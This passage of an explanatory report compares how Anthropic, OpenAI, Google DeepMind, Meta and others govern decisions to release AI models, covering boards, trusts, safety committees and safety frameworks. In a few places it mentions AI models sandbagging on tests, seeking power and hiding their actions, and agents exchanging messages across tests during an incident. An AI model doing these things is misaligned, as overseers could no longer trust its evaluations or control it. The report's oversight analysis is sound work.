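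| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust votes only on its own four seats. The founders' share decides almost everything else that shareholders vote on, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust's power and the founders' shouldn't be added together, because they apply to different votes.

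That gives the founders a much larger share of the votes than of the company's stock. Dario Amodei owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg reports that the co-founders each had about 240 million Class A shares before the sale. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. Those figures imply that the seven co-founders together owned roughly a tenth of Anthropic. According to the filing, anyone who buys Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

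The founders have to act as a group, which makes their control less personal than Zuckerberg's. The seven are the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the group. According to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), each founder may also name successors in ranked order, but the names are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell who would inherit a say in the company.

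The listing also changed who fills the three non-trust seats. Before that, investors had their own seat, which Razavi held. Now the general vote fills all three, and the founders decide that vote, so they have gained control of the investors' former seat. The trust kept its four seats.

The employees' Class E shares are the hardest part of the design to assess. A month before the filing, Business Standard (*Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, 2026) described them as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Zinner (*Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval.

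The most likely reading of these details is that the founders must approve one of the trust's directors, and that an employee vote decides if the two sides disagree. The trust could then be sure of filling only three seats, and would need the support of either the founders or the employees to fill the fourth. It could not count on the employees. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, but they also own stock that would lose value in a long delay. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board that had dismissed him.

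### Counting the votes

Directors owe their duties to the company, not to whoever elected them, and they need not vote in blocs. But suppose that they did, in a dispute over whether to stop a launch:

| Situation | Trust-elected directors against the launch | Directors for the launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The board stops it |
| One trust seat empty, or one trust-elected director absent | 3 | 3 | Tie |
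| All seats filled, but one trust-elected director favours the launch | 3 | 4 | The launch goes ahead |
| One trust seat empty, and one trust-elected director favours the launch | 2 | 4 | The launch goes ahead |

The trust's majority depends on one person. A resignation, an illness or a conflict of interest is enough to remove it.

Under the charter in force on October 7, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in any even split between the trust's directors and the rest. The trust could have prevented this by replacing Kreps. It is unclear whether the charter Anthropic adopted for the listing kept the tie-break.

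Even if Anthropic dropped the rule, a tie would probably help management. A Delaware board normally acts by a majority of the directors present, so a tied motion fails. If managers can launch a model without asking the board, opponents need to pass a motion to stop them, and three votes out of six aren't enough. Three votes could block a launch if the company's rules required the board to approve each one.

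A tie could also protect the chief executive's own job. He couldn't use a casting vote on his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest, but the motion would fail at 3 to 3 without it. It would pass, 3 to 2, only if he also had to give up his ordinary vote.

The trust can remove the directors it appointed, so a director who sided with management against the trust's wishes might lose the seat. Removal would help with the next decision, but it would not undo the release of model weights that the company had already published.

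### Is the trust powerless?

Critics have doubted the trust almost since Anthropic announced it. Their oldest complaint is about a provision, disclosed by Anthropic in 2023, that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority had to be. Amazon and Google were already big investors, and critics could also imagine an activist fund buying enough shares to pass the threshold, installing managers who cared only about profit, and selling its stake once the price rose.

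The defence was that trustees also need a check, because five people whom nobody can remove might turn out to be foolish or corrupt, and that a very high threshold would let shareholders act only in an extreme case. One suggestion was to give small shareholders, such as employees, more weight in the vote, so that two or three large investors couldn't decide it.

The new share structure mostly removes the threat from an activist fund. Zinner reports that after the listing Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but all of it is Class N, which carries no general vote. Class A shareholders together have 49.9% of that vote. As long as the founders vote together, no outsider can assemble a majority, let alone a supermajority.

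The Class F share already protects Anthropic from impatient investors, so the trust adds little protection against them. The trust matters most as a check on the seven founders, but it looks weakest there if Mowshowitz is right that they can overrule it with the employees' help. Persuading thousands of staff to vote against the trust would at least be public and embarrassing. Changing the structure also requires substantial agreement from several parties, according to Stokel-Walker.

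Critics also say the trust has been slow to fill its seats, and the record supports them. The trust took until April 2026 to reach a majority, then left a seat open for months after losing that majority. Its defenders can say that good directors for a company like Anthropic are scarce, since many qualified people work for its competitors, customers or suppliers. loops presumes that Kreps himself left over a conflict of interest. But an empty seat was known to give the chief executive the casting vote, and the trustees could have appointed someone adequate while they looked for someone better.

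Critics have also complained about secrecy. In October, loops observed that the charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, so any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have required the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, also called the trust opaque.

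According to the final prospectus, the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. The notice gives Amodei, a founder, time to object to a new trustee, but not the power to veto one.

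Annual terms also make the trustees depend on one another. A trustee who wanted to confront the company could lose the position within a year if the other trustees preferred to avoid conflict. When four trustees are in office, three must agree to appoint a fifth, so two can keep the seat vacant.

### Who the trustees are

Four people held the trust's five positions when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, and one position was vacant:

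- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on national security.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. He joined in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security. His appointment, in October 2026, was the subject of Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

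Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four current trustees cover the last three fields well, but none has made a career in AI safety. Christiano, a trustee who had, left in 2024. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety and expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

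One reply is that trustees choose directors rather than assess models, and having seen institutions fail, as Bernanke did in 2008, may help more with that than technical expertise. Trustees can also hire experts. They chose Narasimhan, who comes from an industry that can't sell a product until a regulator has reviewed the evidence on its safety. He and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee.

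This reply works better in ordinary times than in a crisis. Suppose Anthropic's researchers disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities during tests, and the directors split 4 to 3 in favour of release. The trustees would have to decide within days whether their own directors had made a serious mistake. If none of the trustees could follow the dispute, they would probably rely on a briefing from the company's managers. Appointing an alignment researcher to the vacant trustee position would be an easy remedy.

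### What happens when the founders leave

Anthropic has planned for a time without its founders. When the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. The trust would still elect a majority. If the Class T share were also gone, a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. KSL reports that, according to Anthropic, the directors would even then have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. Courts, however, give directors wide latitude in applying those provisions.

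Directors will also face pressures that no charter controls. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Several of its suppliers are also shareholders, with contractual rights over when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner stresses that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, a director who proposed stopping sales for six months would have to explain how the company would pay its bills. The $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from the share sale makes that easier for about a year.

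### From choosing directors to stopping a launch

Even a trust with all its seats filled has only indirect power over a particular model. Bilanz says the trust can stop company decisions, while Popular AI notes that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The October charter helps reconcile the two accounts. It required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then try to prevent the transfer through the directors they had elected.

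Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and adds that the founders helped choose the first trustees. He also told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Without such a requirement, managers could launch a model before the directors voted on it, and the trust's majority on the board would have no say in the release.

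## Giving a board committee power to stop a release

A company can require managers to get the directors' approval before launching each model. A full board is poorly suited to this job because most boards meet only a few times a year and most directors know more about business than about AI. OpenAI gives the job to a small committee of directors instead.

### What such a committee needs

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates a safety body. The paper uses "ethics board" for any group meant to promote ethical behaviour in a company, whether or not its members are directors, but most of the choices also apply to a board committee.

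The most important choice is whether the body can only advise or can also block a decision. An advisory body depends on the goodwill of the people it advises. Schuett and colleagues think binding decisions would probably be more effective, but expect many companies to resist them because they would lose power. A group of employees can hardly bind its own company, since senior managers can disband it. A separate legal entity can do so through a contract, but a company that expects billions from a new model might launch anyway and pay for the breach. The contract also has to specify who can override the body. One option is to let the company's directors override a decision, but only by a majority at least as large as the one by which the body made it.

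Members need protection from people who may dislike their decisions. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only for a special reason, such as a breach of the body's charter, and never because of how a member had decided a case. A company can also use funding to put pressure on members. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on posts on Facebook and Instagram, had a budget of $20 million a year, which Meta paid into a trust several years ahead. This made it harder for Meta to cut the budget in response to an unwelcome ruling.

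Members with both expertise and time are hard to find. Someone who knows how to test a model may need days to check the evidence on a new one, and people with that knowledge usually already have demanding jobs, often at a competitor. None of the outside boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at seemed to require full-time work. The one at Axon, which makes Tasers, held two official meetings a year.

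Members who work a few hours a month have to rely on what the company tells them, and the company may leave out bad news, deliver it late or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise combining several sources and checking them against one another. They expect internal auditors and outside assessors to be the most objective, and suggest that members get to know a few trusted employees. A body with its own staff could do much of this work between meetings.

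Voting rules, too, can determine whether a model is released. Suppose a committee needs four of its five members present to vote, and two are travelling. The launch waits if every launch requires the committee's approval, but it proceeds if launches go ahead unless the committee objects. The committee also has to be able to call its own meetings and see test results before the company has promised customers a release date.

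Regularly publishing its decisions gives a committee some protection, because outsiders can then put some pressure on the company while the members stay in their posts. Members can also apply pressure by resigning publicly, but only once. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board did so in 2022, after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board.

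Even a well-designed committee could do harm. Staff who expect it to catch mistakes may test less carefully, which would be dangerous if its members only skimmed the results.

### How OpenAI's committee gained its power

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024. Earlier that month, two leaders of the company's safety work had left: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) noted that people might question why Sam Altman, the chief executive, was on the new committee after such criticism.

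At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It had four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of security, according to OpenAI (2024). The employees understood the models better than most directors could, but they were judging their own work. Altman could help write a recommendation, vote on it as a director and then carry it out as chief executive.

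Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety and robustness of AI models, joined the committee that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member. In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Altman left and Kolter became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

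*Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that OpenAI's safety committee could now supervise safety tests and delay launches. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) was less definite. It said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which still included Altman, and that company leaders would brief the committee on test results. It was therefore unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

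### The terms agreed with California

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed the memorandum that allowed the company's recapitalisation to proceed. The memorandum keeps the committee at the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, so the for-profit company's directors can't abolish it. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

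This resembles the outside body with a contract that Schuett and colleagues describe, but the sanction is stronger. If the company broke the contract, the Foundation could replace its directors.

The memorandum confirms that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. This matters because staff write the thresholds before they have seen the model. Suppose a new model scores just below the threshold for help with biological weapons, but the testers suspect that it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. A committee that could only enforce the thresholds would have to allow the release. OpenAI's committee can block it or require a milder measure, such as limiting the model to vetted laboratories until the testers know more. The milder options make the power easier to use, because members need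 less certainty to require them than to stop a launch.

The committee's members must also consider only the mission when making safety decisions, so lost revenue is not a valid reason to release a model. A member could still argue that a delay would hurt the mission by letting a less careful competitor get ahead, and that argument might be hard to tell apart from a commercial one.

The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The attorney general receives the contract and any important amendment to it, and the Foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

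Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal. How active that role is depends partly on the contract, which OpenAI has not published. The memorandum defines the approval right as "consistent with current practice", but outsiders haven't seen that practice either.

The committee has explicit power over releases. It also oversees model development, but it is unclear whether a large training run or the internal use of a new model needs its approval. That depends on how the contract defines "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish that part of the contract.

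### Who sits on the committee

The memorandum bars the committee's chair, Kolter, from also being a director of the company. Otherwise he might both approve a launch plan and judge its safety.

The chair is not on the company's board and could have been left poorly informed, so the memorandum lets him attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He also receives whatever the directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about AI safety and security.

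The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who did not also serve on the company's board, one of them the committee's chair (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Ten months later Kolter was still the only one, as Not For Private Gain complained. OpenAI had added two directors in the meantime, but each joined both boards.

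Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026 met the requirement weeks before the deadline. The memorandum guarantees only the chair an observer's seat on the company's board, but Christiano has one too. He can therefore learn of a planned model early and question it in front of the directors who will decide on its budget.

If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all still serve, the committee has five members, and three of them are also directors of the company. Kolter and Christiano would then need one more vote for a majority to halt a release.

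Christiano also has technical knowledge that few directors share. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a now-standard way of training models on human feedback, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He advises the American government's centre for testing AI models, but will take no part in its work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

Christiano joined the OpenAI board because he thinks a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control could happen soon. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He presented these numbers as personal beliefs, not the output of a model.

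Christiano starts from the possibility that AI will soon be able to do all the work of AI research, which would set off recursive self-improvement. He thinks algorithms could improve more within six months than they have in almost a decade. Companies also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He sees recent incidents as evidence that this worry is more than theoretical. If companies build superintelligent AI without much more reliable alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

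Christiano doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, which he believes would take national and international coordination. But a single developer can strengthen its safeguards, slow down when necessary and share evidence about its risks. He joined OpenAI because he thinks it could make a significant difference by doing these things. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

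By that standard, Christiano's appointment counts for little until the committee does something outsiders can check. But it does make the committee harder to ignore, because he has said publicly that OpenAI is not yet doing enough, and many people would want to know why if he resigned in protest.

### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic's counterpart is its board's safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, so the founders can't remove them for delaying a model. Neither is an AI researcher, and unlike the members of OpenAI's committee, they must also weigh shareholders' interests. In 2024 Anthropic said its board had the final say on releasing new frontier models, but two of the board's few directors at the time were the company's top executives.

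It isn't clear that the board still has that role. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that the filing shows who can pause a release, and that investors should test whether this authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing requiring managers to defer to the board. Both could be right, since a filing can give someone the power to pause a release without requiring the board to approve every release. The OpenAI memorandum is more specific about the committee's power to halt a model.

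In 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on AI, then closed it a week later after protests over some of the members. According to Schuett and colleagues, DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. But senior managers can take influence away from a committee of employees whenever they want. Alphabet's audit committee is more secure, but it covers the risks of a very large business.

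Microsoft had an internal advisory committee on AI ethics with about 20 members in 2023. Its board has a committee on environmental, social and public policy matters, whose work includes responsible AI. The board committee oversees policy, which is different from approving individual models.

Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about what people post, but not about which models the company releases. A closer precedent is the privacy committee that the Federal Trade Commission imposed on the company, then called Facebook, in a 2019 settlement. Its members had to be independent, and only a supermajority of the board could remove them. A regulator could require a committee with the same design to oversee dangerous models, even at a company whose founder controls most of the votes.

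### How much the committee has done

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and had delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back.

This sworn testimony shows that the committee does more than read reports. But Kolter didn't explain which models were late, by how long or why, so the absence of pushback doesn't establish how much authority the committee has. If the company accepted a two-month delay on an important model without argument, the committee has a great deal of authority, but a three-day delay while staff finished paperwork would show much less.

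OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A public explanation of a delay could reveal a weakness in a model to attackers, and members might hesitate to ask for more time if each request became news. But OpenAI could publish a yearly list of delays, with the length of each and the general reason for it. The memorandum already requires the company to report publicly on its mission every year, and that report could include the list.

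Time and staff are a bigger worry. All the members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people to make grants. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so this may not be his full view of the Foundation's role.

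OpenAI's committee has a right to more help, which makes its apparent lack of staff harder to excuse. The Foundation's board has the last word on what support it reasonably needs, so it could ask for five full-time analysts and enough computing power to repeat the most important tests. If it hasn't, the board shares responsibility with the company's managers.

The committee also depends on managers for evidence. Before it sees a model, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025). Kolter and Christiano know enough to notice a weak test, but they can't easily tell if a test is missing because nobody ran it or told them about it.

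Outsiders could help with this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four independent organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They would help the committee most if they could report to it without going through management. Employees are another source of information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed their concerns to the committee, among others. By then they had lost access to the company's systems.

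A committee that gets involved only before a release may receive good evidence too late. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, when there was no launch to halt. As early as May, OpenAI staff had seen agents from separate tests exchanging messages but had not understood what it meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing the investigation. To prevent another such incident, the committee would need to hear about warning signs while managers were still deciding whether to keep the tests running.

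## Deciding on a release inside management

Staff have usually tested a new model, written up the results and told the chief executive what they think before a board committee hears about it. A company's safety framework is supposed to describe these steps. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the testing organisation METR. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the frameworks generally left it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. OpenAI's is the easiest to follow because it names the person who decides.

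### One model's path through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still applied the 2025 version to its Astra model in September and does not seem to have published a replacement by early December.

The framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, with two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented danger. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

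Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that seems unusually good at biology, and the product team wants to launch it next month.

1. Deciding whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different departments, has the final word, so the product team can't escape review by calling the model a minor update.

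2. Testing. Staff run automated tests with scores, set in advance, that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker may get past the refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The testers can't stop the launch.

3. Judging the capability. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It considers the test scores but makes a "holistic judgment". It can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or outside experts.

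4. Judging the safeguards. If the model is at the High level, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited launch. The framework doesn't list a plain recommendation against release among the options, and it tells the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

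5. Deciding. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.

6. Oversight by the board. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. The committee can also halt the release under the memorandum with California.

The Safety Advisory Group can slow a launch only if the chief executive lets it. The framework says that he can decide without the group's participation, and that the group can't "filibuster". He also appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so he can also change the thresholds that are meant to restrain him.

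The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove management's power to override the group. The case for keeping that power is that someone must be able to act when a group of colleagues can't agree, and the chief executive answers to a board, while the group's members answer mainly to him. A less drastic change would be to make every override visible. OpenAI already records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, which makes a secret override difficult. But the framework doesn't explicitly require the chief executive to tell the board committee that he has rejected a recommendation. If he didn't, the committee would have to ask or hear about it from someone else.

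Alongside its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers its legal duties. This serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's law and summarises the one it keeps under the European code. It uses the legal definition of catastrophe, which starts at about 50 deaths, so a model could pose a risk covered by one document but not the other. The section on allocating responsibility names two OpenAI companies and the board of the Irish one, but no executive, and refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details.

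Both documents have weaker rules for models that OpenAI uses internally. The *Preparedness Framework* covers internal agents only if they substantially advance the frontier, though it also requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model. The legal framework covers the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight "in some cases". The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess these risks before staff start using a model widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment, including close monitoring of models that staff use.

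### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives the central role to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the version in force in 2025, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the officer and the chief executive decided together whether to go ahead. Before acting, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need the consent of either.

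Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models, with its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. The report also covers internal models if Anthropic decides that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Most staff can read an unredacted copy.

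The officer and the chief executive probably still make ordinary release decisions between them. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval for models above a certain capability level, which implies that version 3.0 doesn't require it.

The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already create. It makes sense to require approval from people outside management, because a company can use marginal risk to justify almost anything once its rivals have behaved badly. But management writes the report, and if it argues that the model's total risk is low, it doesn't need the marginal argument and the approval rule doesn't apply.

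Under version 3.2, introduced in April, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and receives regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. In a dispute over a model, the trustees therefore no longer have to rely only on managers' accounts. However, the power to request a review doesn't include the power to hold the release until the review is finished.

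A risk officer's independence depends on what other job he holds. Jared Kaplan took over the role in October 2024 while also serving as Anthropic's chief science officer. He understands the models, and as one of the controlling co-founders he is hard to intimidate. But the European code's standard arrangement would separate the executive who monitors risk from those who run research. Still, of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Anthropic's described anything like an executive risk officer in detail.

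### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind spreads the review over several councils. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* named three:

- The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from very advanced AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led it in 2025.
- The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against Google's AI principles. Its chairs in 2025 were the laboratory's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its head of responsibility, Helen King.
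- The Trust and Compliance Council belongs to Google as a whole.

When a model came close to a dangerous capability, Google staff would write a response plan for an appropriate council to approve. If the model reached that capability, staff would also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. Google would make the model generally available only after a governance body had accepted the safety case.

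On paper, Google DeepMind's arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's, because a council gives approval, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. But the framework listed the three councils as examples of bodies that might give approval, without specifying which one decides. Their known leaders were also senior managers. If Legg's council rejected a safety case and Demis Hassabis wanted to launch, the framework had no rule for whose view would prevail, or whether Sundar Pichai could overrule them both.

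Google DeepMind has since added provisions on misalignment and internal deployment to the framework, but the updates don't seem to have settled this question. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and establish clear authority over the decision.

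The councils may well work better than this suggests. Colleagues who have reviewed models together for years can have a lot of influence even without a rule about deadlocks. But outsiders can't tell whether they do, and new executives could change the custom without amending the framework.

### Meta, xAI and the companies with no framework

Meta's 2025 framework gave the release decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg can overrule any of the team's decisions. At the "high" level of risk, Meta would not release the model and would limit access to a core group of researchers. At the "critical" level, it would stop development if it couldn't reduce the risk.

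*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that Meta's risk thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This leaves room for interpretation. If a competitor has already released a model with the same abilities, managers can argue that Meta's model enables nothing unique.

xAI relies more than most companies on numerical benchmarks, which ought to leave less to judgment. But its framework describes them as measures that the company "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A number has little effect if nobody has to act on it. In practice the decision presumably belongs to Elon Musk or someone he trusts with it.

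Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had published no framework when the institute gathered its evidence in June 2026, though Z.ai had some measures against threats from internal use. The institute criticised all three for leaving existential safety to government guidance.

The institute also called on the French company Mistral to publish a full framework. Under the European code, signatories such as Mistral supply frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials may have seen more than the public has. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that its customers can build in the controls they need because they hold the models' weights, and that open scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding safety questions in private. This is a fair point about concentrated power, but Mistral also decides in private whether to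 publish its models' weights.

### The procedures side by side

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | Who hears about it | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse the decision, and its safety committee can halt a release | Safety committee; staff can request a summary | In part: major internal agents, and Critical models during development |
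| Anthropic | Staff who assess the risks | Probably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the board and trust must both approve a report that relies on marginal risk | Board, trust and most staff | Yes, if Anthropic judges that the model adds significant risk |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the response plan or safety case | One of several councils, on paper | Unclear; probably Hassabis or Pichai | Unclear | Yes, since an update to the framework |
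| Meta | Staff who assess the risks | A leadership team (2025 version) | Zuckerberg | Unclear | In part: limits on staff access at high risk (2025 version) |
| xAI | No known body | Unclear | Musk | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, Mistral | No published procedure | No published procedure | No published procedure | No published procedure | No published procedure |

No company in the table gives its safety staff a veto that binds the chief executive. Google DeepMind's councils might have one, if their approval is as binding as it appears to be.

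### How the promises to pause changed

Under the original frameworks, a chief executive who went ahead without adequate safeguards would have broken the company's promise to stop. In December 2025, METR still counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

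Anthropic made the clearest break. It used to describe its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Even then, the policy let the company use interim measures to reduce the risk if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once. Williams and Freund trace how another exception, concerning competitors, broadened. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

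Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic still commits to some measures whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Other measures became recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model. Anthropic will adopt these if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November looks voluntary, since the policy no longer commits Anthropic to pausing.

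Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company would not deploy a model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, or continue developing one that still scored "critical" (OpenAI 2023, summary). In the 2025 version, OpenAI still promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Specifying safeguards is easier than putting them in place, though a separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

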